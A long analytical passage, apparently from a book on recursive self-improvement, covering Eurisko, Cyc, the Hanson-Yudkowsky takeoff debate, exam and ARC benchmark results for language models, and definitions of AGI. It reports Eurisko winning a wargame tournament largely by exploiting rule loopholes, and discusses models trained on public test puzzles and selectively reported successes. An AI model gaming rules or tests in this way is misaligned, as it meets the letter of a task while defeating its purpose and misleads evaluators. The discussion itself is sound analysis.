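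Eurisko settled on a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Most human entrants brought about twenty ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, 15 enemy ships and 81 of Eurisko's were left after the first exchange of fire. After three more exchanges, 1 enemy ship and 46 of Eurisko's were left. Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that hardly anything could hit. The idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side.

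Eurisko won the national tournament in July 1981, although Lenat had never played the game or watched anyone play it. The organisers then changed the rules in ways that made much of the fleet useless. Lenat ran the program again, and its general rules still applied, so it won in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships. According to Johnson, the organisers told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, and he stayed away.

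Lenat went through Eurisko's results every morning, threw out rules he thought invalid and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. The split is only his guess, but he had more reason than anyone to overstate the program's share.

Eurisko also found mostly loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat admitted that little of this would help a real navy. Although he was about to devote his career to giving machines common sense, he thought Eurisko's lack of it had been an advantage, because the program had few preconceptions about how a fleet ought to look.

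### Why the improvement ran down

Lenat's explanation begins with why AM had worked. AM stored each mathematical idea as a short piece of Lisp and made new ideas by altering the code. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to the code for one useful idea often gives the code for another. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set whose members are all sets gives lists of lists, which is a good concept too. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, small changes produced useful ideas less and less often.

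Rules of thumb were worse from the start because many had conditions or actions more than a page long. If each line of a rule had, say, a 95% chance of still making sense after a random change to it, a three-line rule would still make sense 86% of the time and a sixty-line rule about 5% of the time. Lenat divided each rule among dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful new rules began to appear. But the program needed about one new kind of slot for every seven rules it found, and choosing good slots was itself a research problem.

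Lenat and Brown gave a similar account in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* in 1984. (John Seely Brown worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.) Finding new rules had turned out to be much harder than Lenat first realised, and success depended on how a program represented its ideas. Neither paper calls Eurisko a failure. Lenat still planned to use it on chip design, where it had found some new circuits, and he wrote that he looked forward to the 1983 tournament. But its results in mathematics did not suggest that it was about to improve rapidly. In about 500 hours of computing, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Of those, 11 were valuable new rules, and none was a powerful rule about set theory or number theory.

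Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko to see what had gone wrong. His *Discovery Systems* (1987) argued that a discovery program can continue only if it can use each new concept to form others. Combining 100 concepts in pairs gives at most 10,000 results, and after that the program must combine those results or stop.

Haase's example is the step that took AM from sets to numbers. AM had noticed that some lists are the same length. It replaced every item in a list with the same token, so that all lists of five items became identical, and Lenat named these lists of tokens "numbers". A reader sees the number five in such a list, but the program had only five copies of one symbol. The rule that made these lists relied on structure that they no longer had, so it never worked again. In Haase's view, Lenat supplied the missing idea by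 naming the lists "numbers".

That is a criticism of AM, and Haase was more favorable about some of the rules it shared with Eurisko. Still, it fits Eurisko's history. Eurisko could use a new rule immediately in its search, which is the feedback loop the Singularity argument relies on. But the loop was not enough, because too few of the new rules made the next ones easier to find. In terms of the growth models, each doubling took longer than the last.

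Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, wrote that AM was a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done follow-up studies to establish what caused its good and bad results. Without a run in which Lenat didn't intervene, or one with half the rules removed, we can't say how much of the discovery came from the program's method and how much from the knowledge he had put into it.

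### The knowledge principle

Lenat came to think that intelligence was mostly knowledge. The abstract of his *The Nature of Heuristics* calls rules of thumb "compiled hindsight", which makes them crystallised ability. On that view, even Eurisko's method of discovery consisted of lessons from earlier work, and the program learned slowly because it had few of them.

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that imitate human experts, generalised this into what they called the knowledge principle. It holds that a system performs at a high level mainly because of the specific things it knows about its task, which would make a clever search procedure a poor substitute for knowing chemistry, for example. They described a threshold of knowledge below which one can't even formulate the problem. Above it, each further piece of knowledge improves performance more than the last, until the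 system is about as competent as an ordinary practitioner.

Expert programs of the time contained detailed knowledge of one subject and none of anything else. A medical program given a description of a rusty car might diagnose measles. Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to address this problem, first at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and later at his own company, Cycorp. His staff would write down, in a formal language, common knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, such as that a mother is older than her child and that a person can't be in two cities at once. From the statement that Ann was in Paris at noon, Cyc could then deduce that she was not in Rome at that time. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a report on the recovery of both programs from public archives, Lenat first intended Cyc as a knowledge assistant to Eurisko.

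People were supposed to enter knowledge by hand only until Cyc had enough to ask good questions and learn the rest by reading. The original plan allowed about ten years for this, but people were still entering knowledge nearly forty years after the start, when Lenat appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*. By then Cyc held tens of millions of statements, and the work had taken well over a thousand person-years. Even at $100,000 per person-year, that labor would cost more than $100 million.

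Cycorp found paying customers and released part of Cyc's collection of statements to the public as OpenCyc. Cyc can also show every step of a deduction, which is still hard to do reliably with language models. But accumulating statements never gave Cyc the ability to take over its own learning. It is the purest case of book learning in this subject, although few of its statements came from books.

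### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that a single project would overtake everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts. ("Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff.)

Hanson's first example was a team of people led by Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart had proposed that a team should build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and so on. By 1968 his team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand amazed professionals. If a few brilliant ideas about self-improving tools could put a small group far ahead, they should have done so for Engelbart's. Instead, his group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that traveling to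 the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the difference was how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers but didn't change their brains. Eurisko is an awkward case for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Eurisko's output became part of the program immediately, but the program still stalled. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson pointed out that Lenat, Eurisko's author, had his own explanation, and that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take that explanation seriously.

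Hanson made that argument in "I Heart Cyc", which MinibearRex, in *Seq Rerun I Heart CYC*, dates to 1 December 2008. He found it plausible that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and that researchers had wasted years by starting each project from nothing. Lenat and Ramanathan Guha had written in 1993 that sooner or later "someone has to bite the Content bullet". Hanson conceded that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense, so he did not expect human-level AI soon. But if content was the bottleneck, redesigning the machine's architecture would not set off an explosion. In "Wrapping Up", a few days later, he imagined twenty deep insights that each made a system twice as effective. Together they would multiply its power by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough for one small project to outdo the world. He also saw no evidence that such a series of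 insights existed.

Yudkowsky replied that what Cyc contained was hardly knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before. In Cyc, "a mother is older than her child" would become something like "G41 is G7 than its G88". Cyc could still make the same deductions, but nothing in it would connect G41 with mothers. Hanson answered that a person whose words all turned into random strings would also be unable to hold a conversation, which is true, although that person could still recognise their mother.

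In his earlier essay "Artificial Addition", Yudkowsky imagined engineers who don't know how addition works and who build a calculator by typing in facts, such as that seven plus six is thirteen. When it fails on a new sum, they conclude that it needs more facts. They would have to enter a million sums to cover every pair of numbers below a thousand, whereas a child needs only a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree with any of this, which seems fair for arithmetic. But nobody knew in 2008 whether common sense has anything like a carrying rule.

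### What happened next

Neither man had described language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Hanson can cite their reliance on text as support for his view. OpenAI's model GPT-3 would have produced noise without the text it was trained on in 2020. That text came to about 300 billion words and fragments of words, hundreds of times as many as Cyc would contain if each of its statements were ten words long.

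But the content alone had been available for years. In 2007, Google engineers trained a model that counted short sequences of words. They used up to two trillion words and fragments, several times as much text as GPT-3 was later trained on. The model improved Google's translations, but nobody thought it was a mind. GPT-3 used far more computing power and a better design, the transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017. So Yudkowsky can claim the learning method for his side. A programmer can write it in a few hundred lines, and it works for both poetry and tax law.

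On Cyc itself he was closer to the truth than Hanson, who had written that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would try to import Cyc's. The leading language models did not depend on it. Hanson also expected AI systems that could use Cyc to arrive well before any that could use ordinary human writing, but the systems that could use ordinary writing came first. A reader of MinibearRex's post had noticed a gap in the argument, which was that people learn nearly everything they know from a starting program smaller than much existing software. If architecture really was overrated, the reader suggested, perhaps the computers were simply too weak, a guess that has held up better than most of the debate.

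Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky about whether one small team would race ahead. He had listed information leaks among the things that keep a winner's lead small, and the transformer design appeared in a published paper that every competitor could read. Several companies, each with thousands of employees and enormous budgets, now build models of broadly similar ability. Yudkowsky can reply that the debate was about machines that redesign themselves, whereas people designed these models.

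Neither man has changed his position much. Hanson gave fifteen reasons to doubt a sudden local explosion in a passage of *The Age of Em* (2016) that Muehlhauser quotes. He argued, among other things, that sixty years of AI research had shown that high-level architecture matters only modestly, and that brains resemble cities and ecosystems, in which having many capable parts matters more than the overall plan. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited did not support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

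The next year AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, won all 100 of its games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out more extreme than his own side of the debate, because a simple design had made centuries of human Go knowledge unnecessary. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, and that success at it shows little about how many separate tools a general intelligence needs. In 2008 Yudkowsky had expected progress to come from people who understood what they were building. By 2025 he and Soares were describing modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, because engineers understand the training process but not what it produces.

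## Language models that pass exams

Cyc's staff typed in common knowledge one statement at a time, but a language model learns from text that people wrote for other purposes. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text that would take a person about 5,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day. If book learning can ever amount to general capacity, it should do so in these models, and they should be able to solve problems that nothing in their training text prepared them for. Such problems are hard to identify because the leading companies don't publish their training text.

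### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take before they can practise. The model scored 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

A percentile depends on who the other candidates are. The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for OpenAI's figure in its report. It does fit a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. But most people who sit the exam in February are there because they failed in July, and they score well below the rest. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups:

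| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract gives about the 48th percentile rather than the 45th. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the grading of the essays, which make up half the marks. The researchers who had given GPT-4 the exam rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

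Even on Martínez's figures, GPT-4 did about as well as an ordinary new lawyer, which no machine had done before. It is less clear what a pass shows about a machine. Human candidates sit the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had so much legal text stored in its parameters that Martínez thinks it was effectively taking an open-book exam. OpenAI had checked for exam questions that appeared in the training data, rerun each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. That guards against memorised answers, but the model had still been trained on the law itself.

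In a less noticed result from OpenAI's report, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American mathematics contest for pupils of about sixteen and under. The 25 problems need no advanced mathematics, but the organisers try to make them unlike textbook exercises. A correct answer earns 6 points and a blank earns 1.5, so a pupil who handed in an empty sheet would have scored 37.5. It would be astonishing for a person to combine this score with GPT-4's law score, and in 2023 nobody could have inferred one from the other. Later models became very good at such contests, so the weakness was not a permanent limit on learning from text.

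### Achievement and intelligence

In *Defining intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) class the bar exam as a test of achievement. They define intelligence as a person's or machine's maximum capacity to reach *novel* goals. Achievement is the skill someone has developed from that capacity in one field through teaching and practice. Examiners expect candidates to have studied the law, so by design the exam isn't novel to them.

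Practice can produce remarkable achievements without making anyone more intelligent. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two students who practised for around 250 hours reached 68 and 82 digits, and the first later reached 106. In another experiment, people who had trained on digits were no better than before at remembering letters.

Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI systems had shown artificial achievement, and perhaps artificial expertise, but that the evidence for artificial intelligence, as they defined it, was weak. Developers often train a system on problems much like the ones in the test, and a high score is then little evidence of how well the system would do on other kinds of problems.

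The distinction is useful but less sharp than it sounds. A bar exam question might describe two neighbours quarrelling over a fence, with details found in no earlier case, so that the candidate has to apply a familiar rule to new facts. Gignac and Szodorai themselves illustrate proper scoring in an intelligence test with a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous", which nobody can answer without having come across the word. Questions vary in how novel they are, and we usually don't know how novel a question is to a language model.

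### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet tried to build this accounting into the definition. He argued that skill at a task tells us little about intelligence, because engineers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several refinements, his measure is

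intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)].

Generalising is harder when the test situations differ a lot from those the system has practised. Suppose two programs learn a new card game to the same standard. Both start with 50 units of prior knowledge, and the difficulty of generalising is 100. One program needs 50 hands of practice and the other needs 50,000. If each hand counts as one unit of experience, the first scores 100 ÷ (50 + 50), or 1, and the second scores 100 ÷ (50 + 50,000), or about 0.002. They play equally well, but by this measure the first is about 500 times as intelligent.

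A language model that needed 5,000 years' worth of reading to write a decent essay scores poorly on Chollet's measure of intelligence, which is efficiency at acquiring skills. Gignac and Szodorai object that Chollet has singled out one ability among many, since psychologists also count memory span and speed of perception as parts of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) makes a milder objection, that efficiency at acquiring skills is certainly one sign of intelligence but probably not the whole of it.

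Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills is only partly relevant to the Singularity argument. A company that wants a better chip doesn't care how much its designer had to read, provided the chip works. Efficiency becomes important when the existing literature has nothing more to teach. A researcher with a new kind of experiment may have only ten results to learn from, while a less efficient learner would need ten million, which no amount of money could buy.

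### One puzzle

Chollet also made a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed a thousand of these puzzles by hand. As Melanie Mitchell explains in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he wanted to compare people and machines without relying on language or other acquired knowledge.

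Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, discuss a puzzle in which every grid has three rows of three cells. One cell in each row is grey, and in the answer the whole row takes on a single colour. With colours chosen for illustration, it might go like this:

| | First example | Second example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | grey on the right → green | grey on the left → red | grey in the middle → ? |
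| Middle row | grey in the middle → yellow | grey on the right → green | grey on the left → ? |
| Bottom row | grey on the left → red | grey on the right → green | grey in the middle → ? |

In both examples, a row turns red if its grey cell is on the left, yellow if it is in the middle and green if it is on the right. The answer is therefore a yellow row, a red row and another yellow row. After seeing only the first example, a solver might guess that the top row always turns green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red, but the top row turns red in the second example.

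No textbook contains this rule, and knowing facts such as the capital of France doesn't help a solver find it. The solver does need to expect that position might matter and that a simple rule is more likely than a complicated one. Chollet tried to limit the expectations a solver needs to those that people have more or less from birth.

### From ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3

For several years, most AI systems failed to solve the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, but the best systems now solve nearly all of them. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, was released in March 2025, when even models that reason at length before answering scored below 10%. In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

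By contrast, Humanity's Last Exam, from January 2025, tests specialist knowledge. Specialists wrote its 2,500 questions on subjects from classics to chemistry, and people who haven't studied the relevant field have little hope of answering many of them. The best models initially scored below 10%, and the same Gemini system later reached 48.4% without tools. We can't directly compare the system's percentages on the two tests, since each depends on how hard the questions are. But scores on both tests rose steeply within about a year, which is not what we would expect if the models were only accumulating facts.

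ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. The system gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by trial and error (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve all the games, but the best model at launch scored about 0.5%.

The later scores depend on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, carries out its moves and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still use. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets long.

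ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard run cost $26,000 and the adapter run $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was tested in the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still eight times as high.

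Other developers have had the same experience. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, say Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with an official score of 30.16%. They are describing their own product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

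Gignac and Szodorai's definition can support either harness's score. It refers to a system's *greatest* capacity, which favours the adapter, but it also requires a standardised test, which favours the harness that treats every company's model alike. The adapter doesn't seem unfair, because nobody would test a person's reasoning by wiping most of their memory after each move. But with the adapter, the score measures the model and its software together. That hardly matters for self-improvement, because engineers can supply the software too.

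ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. In a statement published by OpenAI, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this a step change in how efficiently a model learns to deal with new environments. If the games were new to Astra, this is the kind of learning Chollet had in mind, and GPT-4 showed no sign of it.

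### When puzzles become an exam

A puzzle test is new to someone only the first time they take it. The Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test similar to the grid of dots and shapes described earlier, has 36 questions. Gignac and Szodorai report that people who took it three times, about 45 days apart, solved roughly two more each time. Later studies attributed such gains to familiarity with the format and better tactics, and found no improvement in reasoning. Machines can practise far more than that. According to one review, the 60 puzzles in the standard version of the test were too few to train an AI system on.

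Chollet published a training set of ARC puzzles so that developers could get used to the format. Beger and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 had trained on those public puzzles, and they think other leading models probably had too. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a system that has practised on the public set still has to work out the rule of a puzzle it hasn't seen. But if a developer generates millions of similar puzzles, fewer of the rules in the real test will be new to the system, and a high score will increasingly measure how well the developer predicted the rules Chollet would choose. The same could happen to ARC-AGI-3.

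One way to find out whether a model has grasped a rule is to ask about it differently. Beger and colleagues took 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and gave five models from early 2026 five further tasks on each. In the grey-cell puzzle, a model would have to:

- write a program that colours any such grid correctly;
- say which of five finished examples follow the rule;
- make up a new example;
- repair a faulty one without changing too much of it;
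- look at three coloured rows and find a grid that could have produced them.

The models produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five further tasks on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles the researchers made, they passed all five on only 1% to 8%. The models also ranked differently on the five tasks. Kimi K2.5 produced the right grid least often, for 63% of the puzzles compared with 73% for MiniMax M2.5, but it passed all five tasks almost twice as often as MiniMax.

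Some of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 90% of the time, with its failures spread at random, would pass all five 59% of the time. The researchers also estimated that the new puzzles were harder than the old ones, so the very low scores don't show how much the models had relied on practice. There is also no human comparison. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it, but they didn't check how many people could pass all five tasks, the first of which requires knowing how to program.

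Beger and colleagues found that when a model had written a correct program and then got another task wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. They give this some weight as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. The percentage adds little, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. The more interesting finding is that a model can write down the rule and still misapply it a moment later, much as the schoolchildren in Delhi could do sums on paper that they could not do at a stall.

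Practice seems to make the puzzles more like an exam, though these experiments can't show by how much. A solver who had only memorised old puzzles would have passed none of the new ones, but the models passed a few and solved considerably more in the ordinary way.

### A general factor in language models

Spearman inferred a common factor from schoolchildren's marks, and researchers can do the same with language models by treating each model as a pupil. Gignac and Szodorai describe two such studies. Burnell and colleagues looked at 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, about as high as in people. Ilić looked at 1,232 models on 22 tasks and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance, compared with 35% to 50% in human test batteries.

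The larger figure doesn't mean that models have more general intelligence than people. The sample mixed small, crude models with large, capable ones. A psychologist who tested toddlers and graduates together would also find a very strong common factor. In addition, many publicly available models are adapted copies of a few originals, so the 1,232 models amount to far fewer independent cases.

A general factor can also appear when no ability helps any other. Suppose three models were trained on one, two and three shelves of books, respectively, in each of law, medicine and chess, and scored 30, 60 and 90 in every subject. Scores would correlate perfectly across subjects, and a single factor would explain all the variation, even though the law books did not improve the medicine scores. A fourth model trained only on three shelves of law books would score 90 in law and fail the other subjects.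 Big companies do improve their models in many subjects at once, so book learning alone could realistically produce a strong general factor.

Size explains only part of the factor. In Ilić's data, the factor correlated at 0.49 with a model's number of parameters, so the two shared about 24% of their variance. In a 2024 paper, Ilić and Gignac considered whether the links between abilities in language models indicate general intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Szodorai had already suggested "artificial general achievement" as the better name.

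The factor shows that the abilities are related, since we can predict fairly well how a model will do on one test from its results on several others of the same sort. To find out why they are related, researchers would have to intervene. They could remove the medical books from the training data, keep everything else and see whether the medical score falls to nothing. Researchers could not run such an experiment on a child, and Gignac and Szodorai see it as a great advantage of machines that researchers can vary one feature, such as processing speed, and see how the correlations change.

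### Ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, proposed to test machines on everything psychologists test in people. They define AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised ability and divides mental ability into broad groups. Ten of these groups count for 10% each. The paper gives profiles for two models:

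| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on the spot | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (out of 100)** | **27** | **57** |

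The first three rows are roughly what schools teach. GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 on them and 28 out of 70 on the rest. Those scores fit a well-read machine with limited general capacity, but the improvement over GPT-4 fits that description less well, because GPT-5 gained 11 points in the school subjects and 19 elsewhere. Ten of those 19 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and seven came from reasoning on the spot, the row closest to fluid ability.

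The zero for storing memories is the most important number in the table. A person knows much more about a new job after a month, whereas GPT-5 could use the text in front of it but was unchanged afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers cover up this weakness by giving models very long texts to work from, and warn that this becomes expensive and fails on tasks that take weeks. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest how much memory matters, because Astra's score rose by 37 points with the harness that let it keep its earlier thinking.

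A simple total can hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way of combining the scores. The choice of method can change the result greatly. For example, GPT-5's geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of its ten scores, is zero because its storage score is zero. If that score rose from 0 to 1, the ordinary total would rise from 57% to 58%, but the geometric mean would rise from 0% to 49%.

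*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the framework covers many areas but doesn't require a system to apply its abilities under new conditions. Developers could in principle train for the ten areas one after another. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions to catch this, which helps detect memorised answers but not thorough preparation.

*A Definition of AGI* also distinguishes AGI from recursive AI, a strategically important kind of system that could carry out all of AI research and development by itself and might arrive before or after AGI. The distinction is sensible because the abilities in the AGI score don't all matter equally to AI research. A sense of rhythm, which counts towards the hearing score, is unnecessary for an AI researcher, while being unable to remember past experiments would be a severe handicap.

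### Strange intelligence

GPT-5.6 Sol is a clear example of uneven ability. OpenAI says the model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. But with the Standard harness, it couldn't get past the first level of a game that people solve without instructions.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that we should expect AI to have "strange" rather than "familiar" intelligence. Familiar intelligence resembles ours, while strange intelligence combines abilities and failures in patterns we rarely see in people. The paper defines general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. It argues that any single number for general intelligence would be arbitrary, because there is no correct list of goals and environments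 and no correct way to weight them. Equally reasonable formulas could give the same system very different scores.

Their examples come largely from image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet a program that had identified it correctly will now be wildly wrong. Critics have concluded that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer with an experiment in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. Humans also make ridiculous mistakes about optical illusions, and nobody takes these as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

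Sceptics therefore can't dismiss a system because of one silly error, and enthusiasts can't infer broad ability from one high score, even on an IQ test. This is right about single tests, but silly errors can still matter. If a system makes a mistake, silly or not, in one of every hundred steps and doesn't notice and correct its mistakes, it will finish a ten-step job without error about 90% of the time and a thousand-step job about once in 23,000 attempts. The answer to the argument about weights, as to Kevin Kelly's similar argument, is to weight abilities by what they contribute to building better machines.

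### The case for a single scale

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model has a capability C, every benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

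Suppose a is 0.1. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. A model 20 points more capable should score 88%, and one 20 points less capable should score 12%. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that predict scores closest to all the published ones.

The index is useful because leading models that do better on one hard benchmark mostly do better on the others too. If some models were good only at law and others only at chess, no set of values would fit. The data determine the values, so nobody has to decide whether law matters more than chess. This is a fair reply to the objection that any single number is arbitrary.

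The index has limits that Chilson and Schwitzgebel would point out. The data cover the benchmarks that people have chosen to build and models that companies train in similar ways on similar text. Neither a pocket calculator nor a human being would fit the scale well. Kimi and MiniMax changed places when somebody asked about the same puzzles in a new way. The index can show that this year's models are ahead of last year's at nearly everything we test, but not whether the improvement comes from a greater ability to learn or from more thorough preparation in every subject, because both would raise C.

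### A model that has read only old books

To distinguish general cognitive capacity from book learning, we would need to know what a system has read and give it a problem whose solution was not in that material. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This experimental version of Luuk's Archimedes example would give the model the knowledge of its time but no textbook containing the theory.

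A single modern preface in a scanned book could reveal the answer to the model. Far less text survives from before 1911 than exists today, so the model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. Researchers could check for this by training a second model on the same amount of modern text and comparing the two on ordinary tasks. The choice of year also matters. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, and in 1911 he argued that gravity bends light. A model trained on those papers would already have part of the answer.

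The person asking the questions can also leak information. The question "Could gravity be a property of the geometry of space?" contains most of the discovery. Einstein had to choose the problem himself, at a time when most physicists were content with Newton's theory. A fairer test would have many questions, some leading to real discoveries and others to dead ends, written by people who didn't know which were which. The experimenters could then count how many hints the model needed.

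People have begun to build such models, though usually for other reasons. Researchers at the University of Zurich and their colleagues trained a family of models called Ranke-4B on historical texts with cut-off dates such as 1913, mainly to study how people of the time thought. The models have only four billion parameters, which is very small by present standards, so it would not be surprising if they failed to discover relativity.

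Unsolved problems in mathematics offer an easier test, because a model can't have read a solution that nobody has published. If Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is correct, the model did more than book learning in the narrow sense allows, though it may have relied heavily on methods it had read about, as human mathematicians do. To judge how general the ability is, we would need a list of every problem the model tried, because a company is more likely to announce the one its model solved than the hundreds it failed on.

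## AI systems that do AI research

Recursive self-improvement requires AI systems to do most of the research that makes the next AI system better. Proving an old conjecture does not do that. For Good's argument, it doesn't matter whether a system that can do AI research owes its ability to general capacity or to reading. The distinction matters more for predicting which parts of the research machines will take over first.

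In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Most of the figures relevant to this claim come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the systems they measure. Outside researchers have made only a few checks.

### The parts of a research project

Suppose a hospital trains a program on past patients' records and then uses it on new patients. If the new patients are older, or the laboratory changes its equipment, the predictions may get worse without anyone noticing. A researcher would like the program to warn of changes in its data.

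The researcher first has to choose a question, such as whether something in the program's internal calculations reveals the change. The next step is to design a test, choosing the data and the existing methods to compare with. The engineering is writing the code, renting the processors and getting the experiments to run. Finally, the researcher has to judge the results. If three signals fail, the idea may be wrong, or there may have been too little data to show anything.

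Engineering is the part of AI research that an AI system can learn best from text. Programmers publish code, manuals and long discussions of error messages, and running the code usually shows within minutes whether a fix worked. Text also helps somewhat with designing experiments, because papers describe their methods. But a paper normally reports only the design that worked, leaving out the ones the researchers abandoned and why.

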